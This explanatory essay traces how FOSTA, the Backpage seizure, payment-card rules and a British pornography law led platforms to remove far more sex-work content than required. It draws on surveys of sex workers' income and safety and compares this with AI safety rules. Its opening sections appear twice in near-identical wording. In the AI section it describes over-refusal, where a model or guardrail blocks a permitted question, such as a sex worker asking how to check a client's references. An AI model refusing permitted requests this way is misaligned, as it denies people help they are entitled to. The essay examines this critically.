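# What platforms' treatment of sex workers teaches about the side effects of AI safety rules

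## What is the history of sex work online, and what does it have to do with AI safety rules?

Sex work is the exchange of sexual services or performances for money between consenting adults. It includes escorting, pornography, stripping and live webcam shows. From the late 1990s, sex workers moved much of their advertising online, along with much of what they did to stay safe. In April 2018, US authorities seized the largest site for these advertisements, and within a week a new federal law, FOSTA, made websites liable for promoting prostitution or facilitating sex trafficking. Many companies responded by cutting back sexual content in general, most of which had nothing to do with trafficking.

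AI companies now apply similar rules. They try to keep sexual, dangerous or criminal material out of what their systems learn and produce, partly by choice and partly because laws require it. The platforms' treatment of sex workers shows what such rules can do to people who were never their target, and why so many people wanted the rules.

### Sex work, sex trafficking and the law

US law distinguishes sex trafficking from sex work by consent and age. The U.S. Code section *Sex trafficking of children or by force, fraud, or coercion* makes it a crime to recruit, transport, advertise or pay for a person while knowing that force, fraud or coercion will make that person perform a commercial sex act, or that the person is under 18. Reckless disregard is enough for most of these acts, but prosecutors must prove knowledge for advertising. Coercion includes violence, threats of financial or reputational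 harm, and threats to misuse the law, such as a threat to have someone deported. If the person is a minor, prosecutors need not prove coercion. Despite the word "trafficking", the crime does not require anyone to cross a border.

A second U.S. Code section, *Definitions* (2018), defines "sex trafficking" as recruiting anyone for a commercial sex act, and reserves "severe forms" for cases involving force or minors. Two people can therefore both quote federal law and mean different things. The narrower, criminal meaning is the useful one for distinguishing a trafficking victim from an escort who works for herself.

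Some people reject the distinction. In WHYY's public radio report *FOSTA-SESTA was supposed to thwart sex trafficking. Instead, it's sparked a movement*, Melanie Thompson argued that the term "sex work" masks harms inherent in prostitution. Thompson survived kidnapping and sexual exploitation from the age of 12 and now works for the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women. Others avoid the label for different reasons. *Sex Workers Built the Internet*, an advocacy project's online history, quotes a report on transgender people in the sex trade, some of whom exchange sex for food or housing and don't think of it as labour. Some performers in legal branches of the trade also want no association with the illegal ones.

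Whether sex work is legal depends on the activity and the place. Adults in the US may make pornography and perform on webcam, within the limits of obscenity law. Every state except Nevada bans prostitution, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Nevada allows it only on licensed premises in 10 counties. Maine has since stopped punishing people who sell sex, but buying it is still a crime there. In Great Britain adults may sell and buy sex, but two escorts who share a flat for safety risk a charge of keeping a brothel. New Zealand decriminalised sex work in 2003, though the law still excludes people on temporary visas. Up to four workers there can share premises without a licence if each controls her own earnings.

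### From Craigslist to Backpage

Sex workers met clients on Craigslist, a free listings site, first through its personals section and later through its "erotic services" section. By 2010 Craigslist led the US market for these ads. That year 17 state attorneys general, worried about prostitution and trafficking, pressed it to act, and in September it removed its adult section. This mostly moved the market instead of closing it. Buyers and sellers went to Backpage, a classified-ads site then owned by the newspaper company Village Voice Media, and GAO describes Backpage as the new market leader.

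A US Senate subcommittee investigated Backpage for 18 months and concluded that the site had knowingly facilitated sex trafficking. *A Critical Analysis of the Enactment of the Allow States and Victims* (DeLacey, 2022) recounts the subcommittee's finding that Backpage deleted words and images suggesting that the person advertised was a child, then published the advertisement anyway. Federal authorities seized the site on April 6, 2018.

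For independent sex workers, these sites replaced the street corner, or the agency or pimp who would otherwise have found their clients. The sites also gave workers time to assess clients. Danielle Blunt, a professional dominatrix in New York who has surveyed other sex workers, told WHYY that heavy policing pushes people on the street to start an encounter as soon as possible, whereas over email she can see how a man behaves before she agrees to anything. This is the simplest form of client screening, the checks a sex worker makes before meeting someone. Other forms are asking for references from other sex workers, confirming the client's identity, and looking him up on a shared list of dangerous men. Some advertising sites offered such lists themselves. In Britain, the charity National Ugly Mugs collects and passes on similar warnings. Its *Why online advertising matters for sex worker safety*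 (2026) puts the total at close to a million alerts a year. That figure presumably counts every copy sent to every member, so it reflects the reach of the warnings more than the number of attackers.

The best data on this come from *Beyond the Gaze*, a 2017 British study by Sanders, Scoular and colleagues that surveyed 641 sex workers who used the internet in their work. 89.4% agreed that the internet let them work without relying on third parties, 85% that it helped them monitor enquiries and screen clients, and 80.7% that it gave them access to other sex workers and their support. Almost two-thirds said they would not do sex work without the internet. But when asked which precautions they took, only 44.2% named screening, and about a third named National Ugly Mugs alerts.

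Contact with colleagues mattered partly because the law kept sex workers apart. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents did not share premises with other sex workers, and some interviewees said they worked alone to avoid breaking the brothel laws. Permission to work together was the legal change respondents most often thought would make them safer. Online forums and private groups provided some of the contact they lacked. Escorts used them to ask each other which towns were worth visiting, or to tell a "buddy" where they were going and when to expect a call.

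The internet also changed how some sex workers got paid. On webcam sites, customers pay by the minute or buy tokens from the platform to tip performers, so performers never have to collect money from a stranger in person. Still, 53.3% of people who did only webcam or phone work had encountered clients in the past five years who paid too little or nothing, about the same share as among independent escorts. Webcam performers also came to depend on a company to pass on their earnings.

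In the year before the survey, 5% of respondents had been physically assaulted and 7.6% sexually assaulted. Sanders and colleagues call levels of violent crime among internet-based workers considerably lower than those in studies of street workers. That comparison can't show that the internet made sex workers safer, since people who manage to set up online probably differ from people on the street in money, housing and much else. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited with the help of other sex workers. Only one was under 18, and the researchers state that their study was not about trafficking.

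Thompson, by contrast, remembers sitting beside her exploiter while he typed her Backpage ads. Street prostitution was dangerous, she told WHYY, but at least she could see a man's face from the car. With Backpage, she saw the buyer only after the job had been accepted. Many buyers were repeat customers who choked or hit her and knew they could easily find another girl online.

I don't think these accounts really contradict each other.

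## What is the history of sex work online, and what does it have to do with AI safety rules?

Sex work is the exchange of sexual services or performances for money between consenting adults, and includes escorting, pornography, stripping and live webcam shows. From the late 1990s, sex workers moved much of their advertising online, along with much of what they did to stay safe. In April 2018, US authorities seized the largest site for these advertisements, and within a week a new federal law, FOSTA, made websites liable for promoting prostitution or facilitating sex trafficking. Many companies responded by cutting back sexual content, including much that had nothing to do with trafficking.

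AI companies now use similar rules to try to keep sexual, dangerous or criminal material out of what their systems learn and produce, partly by choice and partly because legislatures require it. The platforms' treatment of sex workers shows what such rules can do to people who were never their target, and why so many people wanted them.

### Sex work, sex trafficking and the law

US law distinguishes sex trafficking from sex work by consent and age. The U.S. Code section *Sex trafficking of children or by force, fraud, or coercion* makes it a crime to recruit, transport, advertise or pay for a person while knowing that force, fraud or coercion will make that person perform a commercial sex act, or that the person is under 18. Reckless disregard is enough for most of these acts, but prosecutors must prove knowledge for advertising. Coercion includes threats of violence, financial harm or reputational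 harm, and threats to misuse the law, such as a threat to have someone deported. Prosecutors don't have to show coercion if the person is a minor. Despite the word "trafficking", the crime doesn't require anyone to cross a border.

A second U.S. Code section, *Definitions* (2018), defines "sex trafficking" as recruiting anyone for a commercial sex act, and reserves "severe forms" for cases involving force or minors. Two people can therefore quote federal law and mean different things by the term. The narrower, criminal meaning is the useful one for distinguishing a trafficking victim from an escort who works for herself.

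Some people reject the distinction. In *FOSTA-SESTA was supposed to thwart sex trafficking. Instead, it's sparked a movement*, a WHYY public radio report, Melanie Thompson argued that the term "sex work" masks harms inherent in prostitution. Thompson survived kidnapping and sexual exploitation from the age of 12 and now works for the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women. Some transgender people in the sex trade avoid the term for different reasons, according to a report quoted in *Sex Workers Built the Internet*, an online history from an advocacy project. Some exchange sex for food or housing and don't think of it as labour, while some who work in legal branches want no association with the illegal ones.

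Whether sex work is legal depends on the activity and the place. Adults in the US may make pornography and perform on webcam, within the limits of obscenity law. Prostitution is banned in 49 of the 50 states, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Nevada allows it only on licensed premises in 10 counties. Maine has since stopped punishing the seller, though buying is still a crime. In Great Britain adults may both sell and buy sex, but two escorts who share a flat for safety can be charged with keeping a brothel. New Zealand decriminalised sex work in 2003, and up to four workers there can share premises without a licence if each controls her own earnings. The law still excludes people on temporary visas.

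### From Craigslist to Backpage

Sex workers first met clients online through Craigslist, a free listings site, using its personals section and later its "erotic services" section. By 2010 Craigslist led the US market. That year 17 state attorneys general, worried about prostitution and trafficking, pressed it to act, and in September it removed its adult section. The market mostly moved to Backpage, a classified-ads site then owned by Village Voice Media. GAO describes Backpage as the market leader from then on.

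After an 18-month investigation, a US Senate subcommittee concluded that Backpage had knowingly facilitated sex trafficking. *A Critical Analysis of the Enactment of the Allow States and Victims* (DeLacey, 2022) recounts the subcommittee's finding that Backpage deleted words and images suggesting that the person advertised was a child, then published the advertisement. Federal authorities seized the site on April 6, 2018.

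These sites let an independent worker find clients without a street corner, an agency or a pimp. They also gave her more time to assess a client. Danielle Blunt, a professional dominatrix in New York who has surveyed other sex workers, told WHYY that heavy policing pushes people on the street to start an encounter as soon as possible, whereas over email she can see how a man behaves before she agrees to anything. This is the simplest kind of client screening, the checks a sex worker makes before meeting someone. She may also ask colleagues for references, confirm the client's identity, or look him up on a shared list of dangerous men. Some advertising sites offered such lists. In Britain, the charity National Ugly Mugs sends out close to a million similar warnings a year, according to its *Why online advertising matters for sex worker safety* (2026). That figure presumably counts every copy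 sent to every member, so it is a better measure of the warnings' reach than of the number of attackers.

The most detailed figures come from *Beyond the Gaze*, a 2017 British study by Sanders, Scoular and colleagues that surveyed 641 sex workers who used the internet in their work. Of these, 89.4% agreed that the internet let them work without relying on third parties, 85% that it helped them monitor enquiries and screen clients, and 80.7% that it gave them access to other sex workers and their support. Almost two-thirds said they would not do sex work without it. But when asked which precautions they took, 44.2% named screening and about a third named National Ugly Mugs alerts.

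Contact with colleagues mattered partly because the law discouraged sex workers from working together. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents did not share premises with other sex workers, and some interviewees worked alone to avoid breaking the brothel laws. Respondents thought that being allowed to work together would improve their safety more than any other legal change. Online forums and private groups provided some of the contact they lacked at work. Escorts asked each other which towns were worth visiting, or kept a "buddy" informed of where they were.

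The internet also changed how some sex workers got paid. On webcam sites, customers tip with tokens bought from the platform or pay by the minute, so performers never have to collect money from a stranger in person. Still, 53.3% of people who did only webcam or phone work had encountered clients who underpaid or didn't pay, about the same share as among independent escorts. Webcam performers also had to rely on a company to pass on their earnings.

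In the year before the survey, 5% of respondents had been physically assaulted and 7.6% had been sexually assaulted. Sanders and colleagues say levels of violent crime were considerably lower among internet-based workers than in studies of street workers. That comparison can't show that the internet made anyone safer, since people who manage to set up online probably differ from people on the street in money, housing and much else. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited with the help of other sex workers. Only one was under 18, and the researchers state that they were not studying trafficking.

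Thompson, by contrast, remembers sitting beside her exploiter while he typed her Backpage advertisements. Street prostitution was dangerous, she told WHYY, but at least she could see a man's face from the car. With Backpage, she saw the buyer only after she had accepted the job. Many buyers were repeat customers who choked or hit her and knew they could easily find another girl on the site.

Both accounts can be true. Screening helps people who handle their own communication with clients and can refuse them. Nearly 95% of the British respondents said they could refuse a client on their own judgement, but a trafficked child can't. A site that gave independent escorts time to think also helped traffickers find buyers faster. In 390 of 466 federal sex trafficking cases active in 2019, the defendants found buyers mainly through the internet, according to figures GAO took from the Human Trafficking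 Institute, a nonprofit. These prosecutions don't measure how common trafficking is, but they explain why lawmakers focused on websites.

### Section 230

Trafficking victims sued Backpage repeatedly and lost, largely because of Section 230, a 1996 US law. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a guide for Congress, describes two main protections. The law does not treat a website as the publisher of what someone else posts. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour, the neighbour can sue the man but generally not the site. A website is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable. A company could therefore leave a post up or remove it without much fear of a lawsuit. Section 230 never blocked federal criminal charges, so prosecutors could still pursue Backpage, but anger at the victims' defeats in civil court led to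 FOSTA.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court weakened Section 230 in another way when it ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook, in litigation over social media addiction. The court held that Section 230 can give a company a defence to liability but not immunity from the lawsuit itself, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports. A company that loses its Section 230 argument early therefore can't appeal at once, and Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns of long and expensive cases. Cope writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the ruling.

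### Two ways of getting it wrong

When a spam filter hides a job offer, it has produced a false positive, meaning it flagged something harmless. If it lets a fake bank message into the inbox, that is a false negative. The filter is a classifier, a program that typically gives each message a score and flags everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more fraud but also hides more job offers. Only a filter that is better at distinguishing fraud from legitimate messages can reduce both errors together.

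GAO lists "new in town" among the insider terms in advertisements that may signal a young person, and Thompson recalls the phrase from the advertisements her exploiter wrote. But an adult escort on tour may use it simply because she is new in town. A site that deletes every advertisement containing the phrase will delete hers too, while keeping them all may leave up an advertisement selling a child. Reading the text more closely may not help much, since Justice Department officials told GAO that advertisements rarely, if ever, indicate that trafficking is taking place.

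Rules can fail a whole group in the same two ways, by blocking its harmless activity (over-restriction) or by failing to shield it from harm (under-protection). With a single cut-off, reducing one error usually increases the other, but a group can easily suffer both because different rules cause them. A platform may close an escort's account and also ignore her when a stalker posts her home address. In the British survey, 56.2% of respondents had received threatening or harassing messages in the past five years, and 37.4% said that somebody had used, without their consent, information they had put online.

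### What counts as an AI safety rule

The AI safety rules that can be compared with FOSTA are layered limits on what an AI system learns, what it will say and who may use it. People often use "AI safety" to mean keeping very capable systems under human control, but these rules are more everyday.

Suppose an escort asks a chatbot how to check whether a new client's references are genuine. The model may lack the information because a pretraining filter, which removes text from a model's training data, took out the forums where sex workers discuss the subject. Even if the model has the information, its developer may have trained it to refuse questions that touch on prostitution. Refusing a request that the developer's own rules should allow is called over-refusal. A guardrail model, a separate program that labels questions and answers as safe or unsafe, may also block the exchange even if the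 main model would answer. Before any of this, the escort may face an identity or age check, which is awkward for someone who works under a pseudonym, as more than nine in ten of the British respondents did online. Evidence is needed to show how often each of these happens.

The outermost layer of rules is the law. In 2026 Minnesota banned "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the ban. A judge denied xAI's last-minute request to suspend the law, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue. Mike Masnick, who dislikes such apps, complained on Techdirt that the law was not limited to images made without consent. If he is right, the ban could also apply to a performer who uses the technology on her own pictures.

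AI safety rules are comparable to FOSTA because both try to stop a grave harm by making intermediaries restrict a broad class of activity. An intermediary is a company that stands between users, such as a website, a payment processor or an AI provider, and it often can't identify individual harmful cases. The people affected also had little part in writing the rules. DeLacey, who reviewed 236 items including the congressional debates, argues that lawmakers and their allies left sex workers out of the discussion of FOSTA even though it was likely to affect them most. AI companies write many of their filters and refusal policies in-house. The comparison has limits, most obviously that a chatbot writes its own answers, while Backpage mostly published other people's advertisements.

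## Why did platforms remove more than FOSTA required?

FOSTA makes it a crime to run a website in certain ways and opens some websites to lawsuits, but it doesn't order any website to take anything down. Each company decides how much it must remove to stay safe, and several well-known companies removed far more than the law requires. The law's vague wording explains some of this, but the larger cause is probably that a company loses very little by deleting a harmless advertisement and might lose a great deal by keeping a criminal one. Card companies and a new British law have since led platforms to behave in much the same way, independently of FOSTA.

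### What the law prohibits

FOSTA's official text, U.S. Congress' *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018), creates a new federal crime, section 2421A of the criminal code. It applies to anyone who runs an "interactive computer service" "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of ...". Almost any website or app with multiple users counts as such a service. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 25 for the aggravated crime, in which the operator promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Five people is not many for a website, so an operator guilty of the basic crime will usually be guilty of the aggravated one. Anyone injured by the aggravated crime may sue. Operators have a defence if promoting prostitution is legal in the place their site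 targets, but they have to prove it, and it doesn't cover the version involving trafficking.

Congress did not define "promote", "facilitate" or "prostitution", as Albert, Armbruster and colleagues point out in *FOSTA in a Legal Context*, a guide they wrote for a collective led by sex workers. In everyday English, to facilitate something is to make it easier. A shared list of violent clients and a payment app both make an escort's work easier.

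FOSTA also amended the existing sex trafficking law, which already punished people who knowingly profited from "participation in a venture" engaged in trafficking. FOSTA defines participation as "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" the trafficking. Members of Congress expected the definition to make websites easier to prosecute, but the Justice Department had warned them in a letter that it would make prosecution harder, because it gave prosecutors more to prove.

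The remaining changes mostly concern Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what users post. A trafficking victim may now sue a website if the "conduct underlying the claim" amounts to the federal trafficking crime. State prosecutors may charge a website for conduct that would amount to either that crime or the new prostitution crime. These exceptions apply even to conduct from before FOSTA passed, and the Justice Department suggested that this might be unconstitutional. Congress kept the part of Section 230 that protects companies when they remove material in good faith, so FOSTA made it legally riskier to keep an advertisement but no riskier to delete one.

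Nothing in the text prohibits lawful pornography, webcam shows or stripping, or advertisements by people looking for a date.

### The case for the law

Many people wanted the law because of Backpage. Besides the edited advertisements selling children, the Senate subcommittee found that the company had deliberately reported too few suspected cases of child trafficking to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). In its *Backpage Update*, NCMEC said that every unreported advertisement was a potential child victim whom it had no chance to help. When Senator Claire McCaskill questioned Backpage's chief executive and senior staff, they invoked their right not to incriminate themselves, according to the U.S. Senate's *They did not turn away ads selling children*. Backpage had closed its adult section to US users hours after the subcommittee published its report, and blamed government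 censorship.

Federal prosecutors could already charge a site like this, but it was unclear whether states could. In *Jane Does v. Reddit, Inc* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recounted that judges had also been reluctant to let victims sue over users' posts, even if the website had taken part in the trafficking. Senator Richard Blumenthal said the bill would give survivors "their day in court". If a site earns money from every advertisement and nobody can sue it over any of them, it has little reason to look closely at what it publishes. This is a good argument regardless of one's view of sex work.

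### Spring 2018

The House passed FOSTA in February 2018. The Senate passed it 97 to 2 on March 21, according to Ifrah Law's *Congress Passes the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking* (2018). On March 23, Craigslist closed its whole personals section, including categories that had nothing to do with sex, citing FOSTA. Federal authorities seized Backpage on April 6. President Trump signed FOSTA on April 11.

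Prosecutors did not need FOSTA to go after Backpage. According to Albert and colleagues, they had mostly used the Travel Act, a much older statute, against the owners of sites that advertise adult services. The Justice Department's arguments in the Backpage case imply that it thought the new crime under FOSTA would be harder to prove, and it had brought only one case under the law by June 2021, according to the ACLU's *How Online Censorship Harms Sex Workers and LGBTQ Communities*.

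Craigslist acted 19 days before FOSTA became law. Waiting for the president's signature would have gained the company little, because the law's exceptions to Section 230 also covered past conduct.

The closures affected people nobody had accused of anything. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, said he lost many clients when Craigslist removed its "therapeutic services" section along with his advertisements. His case appears in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2023), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on a constitutional challenge he had joined. Google Drive removed files and blocked users, and Reddit closed forums. Some organisations censored themselves. Woodhull, an advocacy group, held back information that might seem to promote sex work, and another group cancelled a tool for sex workers to report violent clients.

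Companies' explanations for these removals deserve some suspicion, since a company that already wanted to drop sexual content could blame Congress. The timing makes Craigslist's explanation believable. It is harder to tell how much FOSTA, rather than pressure from advertisers, led social media companies to adopt stricter terms of service afterwards.

### Why deleting is cheaper than keeping

A simple calculation shows why a company might delete so much. Let p be the chance that an advertisement is illegal, B its value to the company if it is legal, and L the company's expected liability if it isn't. Keeping the advertisement is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, while removing it is worth nothing either way. The company therefore does better by removing it when pL is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

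p > B / (B + L)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an advertisement earns the company $5 and that an illegal one would cost it an average of $1 million, for example through a 1-in-20 chance of a $20 million judgment. The threshold is 5/1,000,005, or about 1 in 200,000, so the company should remove the advertisement unless it is at least 99.9995% sure the advertisement is legal.

Moderators can't be sure enough from a few lines of text that an advertisement is legal, so closing the whole section starts to look sensible. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 advertisements are illegal and the company can't tell which. If the section earns about $500,000 but exposes the company to $10 million in liability, the company will remove all 100,000.

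This calculation leaves out the worker's own loss. If losing the advertisement costs an escort $5,000 in work, and B is set to that amount instead of $5, the threshold rises to about 1 in 200 and the same section stays open. But the company doesn't bear her loss, and she can rarely make it compensate her. As Albert and colleagues note, removal by a private company usually doesn't violate the First Amendment, which leaves users with little legal recourse.

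The calculation also leaves out the harm to a trafficked child, because L is only what the company would have to pay. That harm may be far greater than L, if it can be priced at all. If we put it at $100 million and still count the escort's $5,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 20,000, and the company should close the section in the example. But this assumes that closing it would prevent the harm. If the trafficker simply moves to another site, the escort loses her income without any benefit to the child.

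The formula also fits Backpage's behaviour before FOSTA. When nobody can sue a company, L is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1, so the company gains by keeping even advertisements that are almost certainly illegal. FOSTA's supporters wanted to raise L for sites like Backpage, but they also raised it for Craigslist.

FOSTA punishes intent and knowledge, so a company's main risk is that a court will find it knew what its users were doing. Even an honest company can add to that risk by reviewing advertisements one by one, because it learns things and its records may later help a prosecutor show what it knew. In the 1990s, a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for comments it hadn't reviewed, and a New York court later held its competitor Prodigy liable because Prodigy moderated its users' posts. In response, companies stopped moderating, according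 to Albert and colleagues, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to encourage them to start again. FOSTA seems to have brought back some of this problem, which a company can avoid by hosting no personal advertisements.

### How the courts narrowed FOSTA

For several years, cautious company lawyers had reason to worry about the word "facilitate" in FOSTA. Alex Andrews challenged the law in June 2018, together with Koszyk, Woodhull and two other organisations. Andrews had co-founded Rate That Rescue, a site where sex workers warn each other about violent clients and compare services such as payment processors. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit allowed the challenge to go ahead, partly because FOSTA arguably prohibited what Andrews was doing.

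In July 2023 the same court upheld FOSTA but read it much more narrowly. The judges held that to "promote or facilitate" someone's prostitution means to aid and abet it, which is roughly to help while intending that it happen. That would include recruiting a sex worker, finding customers for her, stealing her passport, or threatening her so that she can't leave. It would not include general advocacy, general safety advice for sex workers, or archives of old web pages. The judges relied partly on how other criminal laws use the same words, and partly on the principle that courts should choose a narrower reading, if one is available, over one that would raise serious constitutional problems.

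The digital rights group EFF, which represented the plaintiffs, called the ruling a significant improvement but said it left much unsettled. The ruling protects advice to sex workers "generally", so it is unclear whether someone may send a list of safe clients to one escort. A web-hosting company that knowingly serves a sex-work business might also be at risk if prosecutors could show intent. Goldman (2023), in *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA’s Constitutionality (By Narrowing It)*, objects that "aiding and abetting" is also not very clear, and that the remaining ambiguity discourages lawful activity.

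The Ninth Circuit had already narrowed the other half of the law, the victims' right to sue, in an October 2022 ruling on a case against Reddit. Most of the plaintiffs were parents whose children appeared in sexual images on the site. Together they had reported such images hundreds of times. Reddit removed some, but users posted them again. The court held that victims can use FOSTA's exception only if the website's own conduct amounts to the federal trafficking crime, which requires actual knowledge and some active part in the trafficking. The judges thought the parents had shown, at most, that Reddit "turned a blind eye". Representative Ann Wagner, the original sponsor of the House bill, had complained before FOSTA passed that the knowledge requirement would deny victims justice. The judges agreed with her that the exception could do little of what Congress first intended, but said they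 couldn't rewrite it.

The Ninth Circuit ruled the same way in August 2025 in a case against Twitter, now X. A trafficker had tricked a 13-year-old boy into making sexual videos, which later spread on the site. According to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA*, the boy and his mother sent Twitter proof of his age, and Twitter replied that it had found no violation of its policies. The court held that failing to remove a video, even one the company knew to be child pornography, was not the "affirmative conduct" that the trafficking law requires. But it let the plaintiffs pursue claims of negligence and of defects in Twitter's reporting system (Berg, 2025, *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X*).

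Lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation represent a boy whose mother reported a sexual video of him at 13, which a company allegedly left up. FOSTA did not reach that company, although it had frightened Craigslist into deleting a massage therapist's advertisements in 2018. The center knows of only one company that victims have successfully sued under the law. It argues that technology lobbyists got Congress to weaken the bill, and that websites now get special treatment, since a hotel may be liable if it merely should have known about trafficking on its premises. The center understandably wants Congress to repeal Section 230 or reform it radically.

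### Did platforms relax?

There is little sign that platforms reopened the sections they had closed after the rulings. Craigslist's personals stayed closed, and in its comments on the 2023 ruling EFF wrote that the major platforms had shown "no inclination to stick their necks out for sex workers". This was an early assessment by the plaintiffs' own lawyers, but the removal formula gives some reason to expect it to hold. Suppose the rulings cut the expected liability for an illegal advertisement from $1 million to $100,000. The threshold for removal would rise only to about a 1 in 20,000 chance that an advertisement is illegal, and the section in the earlier example would still close. Reopening would also take work and might attract bad publicity.

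The technology lawyer Kendra Albert offers a broader explanation, in which criminal law matters as much as the risk of lawsuits. *FOSTA in Legal Context*, the published version of the earlier guide by Albert, Brundige and Lee, concludes that the changes to Section 230 made relatively little difference to websites' immunity in most circumstances, while the new criminal provisions could cover vast amounts of speech. The lawsuits and state charges that FOSTA allows against websites all depend on conduct that would be a federal crime, so the more broadly a company's lawyers interpret the criminal provisions, the more lawsuits they have to fear.

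*Five Reflections from Five Years of FOSTA/SESTA* (Albert, 2022) argues that the law led to both deplatforming and more criminalisation, and that decriminalising sex work would do more to prevent exploitation. Decriminalisation would presumably also give companies less reason to remove content. FOSTA offers a defence where promoting prostitution is legal, which is now almost nowhere outside Nevada. If it were legal in most states, a site that carried escorts' advertisements could use that defence in those states. The site would still have to worry about trafficking, so some over-removal would probably remain.

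Section 230 has become less useful to companies because the Ninth Circuit ruled against Meta in August 2026 that they cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects their Section 230 argument. The case did not involve FOSTA, and the ruling did not settle whether Section 230 protects Meta from claims that its products are addictive, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs. The trial judge had found that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, according to the appeal opinion, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (on FindLaw).

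The delay gives companies a reason to remove posts because they have to pay their lawyers even in cases they win. If one lawful post in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs $1 million to fight, the average legal cost is $10 a post. A company that earns $5 from each post would be better off removing them all, even if it were certain that every one was legal. EFF expects the ruling to push companies toward such removals, especially small companies, which can't afford years of litigation as Meta can.

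### Card companies and Britain's pornography law

Payment companies can create the same pressure without a new law. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks that handle payments for adult sites to certify that the sites check the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in a video, and review videos before publishing them. These rules address a real abuse, the sale of videos of children and of people who never agreed to appear. But a site that doesn't meet them, or whose bank fears that it might not, can lose the ability to take card payments for anything.

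In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site that made most of its money from adult content, announced that it would ban that content from October, and blamed its banks. A week later it reversed the decision, as *Sex Sells, But Not Online* recounts in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law. The company's revenue in 2020 was $400 million. If a single illegal video carried even a 1-in-100 chance of costing it a year's revenue, L would be $4 million, four times the figure in the first example, and the company could lose that revenue without a court case.

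In the most recent case, new provisions of Britain's Crime and Policing Act made it a crime, from November 6, 2026, to possess or publish pornography that shows strangulation, suffocation, or certain kinds of roleplay about sex between close relatives. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Cole (2026) calls the law vague in *UK Sex Workers Wake Up to Sites Purging Their Content* and says it could seemingly extend to gagging and face-sitting.

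That same day, creators found that Clips4Sale, a site that sells mainly fetish videos, had hidden hundreds of their clips from British buyers. The company had emailed them the day before. Sophia Truee lost 392 of 506 videos. Another creator, Madame Caramel, was left with 198 out of 900, and a third counted 931 restricted clips. Truee's videos show her alone, talking to the camera, so they can hardly show one person strangling another, though a script about relatives might fall under the roleplay ban. These counts come from the creators, and nobody has published an independent tally of how many of the hidden clips were illegal. But Clips4Sale told creators who appealed that the restriction was "a precautionary measure" and didn't necessarily mean that their clips contained anything prohibited.

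Clips4Sale promised to review the clips, including their titles and tags, and to restore those that passed. But it hid the clips before checking them, in the weeks before Black Friday, one of the best sales periods of the year. Truee said the site had flagged her videos as needing edits without telling her what to change. The restriction also protected the company better than it protected the creators. It applied only to sales in the UK, and a creator living there who kept a banned clip on her own computer could still go to prison for possessing it.

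## What do sex workers report about their income and safety after 2018?

Most sex workers who have answered surveys since 2018 say they earn less than before, and many say they feel less safe. Sex workers' organisations ran or helped to run the main US surveys, and all the respondents were volunteers. The reports of lost income are consistent enough to believe. The evidence on violence is weaker, and one often-cited survey did not measure the increase its authors describe.

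### Before the pandemic

Danielle Blunt, the dominatrix who told WHYY about assessing clients by email, ran an early survey with Ariel Wolf, a researcher and former sex worker. About 18 months after FOSTA became law, they posted a questionnaire on Twitter and circulated it through DecrimNY, a New York coalition that campaigns for decriminalisation. Within a month, 98 people who worked online had answered. *Erased* (2020), their paper on the survey, also covers interviews with 38 members of Whose Corner Is It Anyway, a group in western Massachusetts for poorer sex workers, most of whom work on the street.

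Among the online workers, 72.5% said their finances had become less stable since April 2018, and 80.6% had trouble advertising. Backpage had been free, and 40% had found more than half their clients there. Almost 46% couldn't afford to advertise on a site that charged. Twenty-one percent had lost access to online safety tools they relied on. Seventy percent noticed a change in how they could reach other sex workers online, usually for the worse. But half had become more involved with other sex workers since the law passed, some of them to protest against it.

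In the Massachusetts group, only 19% reported less stable finances. Most of them didn't know what FOSTA was, and about one in 20 had steady use of a mobile phone over the past year. They shared warnings about violent clients on paper and by word of mouth, so they depended little on the websites that closed. They were also much poorer to begin with. None felt financially secure, and 78% had no bank account. Four in ten had noticed more people working on the street since Backpage closed, which may mean some online workers had moved there. Blunt and Wolf call this group's answers largely inconclusive, because the sample was small and many interviews were incomplete.

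In Blunt and Wolf's table, 36% of the online workers had experienced violence at some time before April 2018, and 33.8% had experienced it since. For the street group, the figures were 22.8% (eight people) and 13.9% (five people). Blunt and Wolf write that about a third of the online workers reported an increase in violence, but the table doesn't show this. Violence against the online workers may still have increased, since the first figure covers everything up to April 2018 and the second covers less than two years. But nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how long each person had worked, and people probably remember recent attacks better than old ones.

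### Four years on

COYOTE Rhode Island, a group of sex workers, trafficking survivors and allies, ran a larger survey in July and August 2022. It recruited on social media and by writing to escorts who advertised online. It accepted only people who had worked both before and after FOSTA. Of these, 332 started the questionnaire and 227 finished it. Income had dropped for 82%. To keep earning, 35% had lowered their rates and 41% had started offering services they weren't comfortable with. One in ten said FOSTA had made them homeless, and 28% said it had made their housing unstable.

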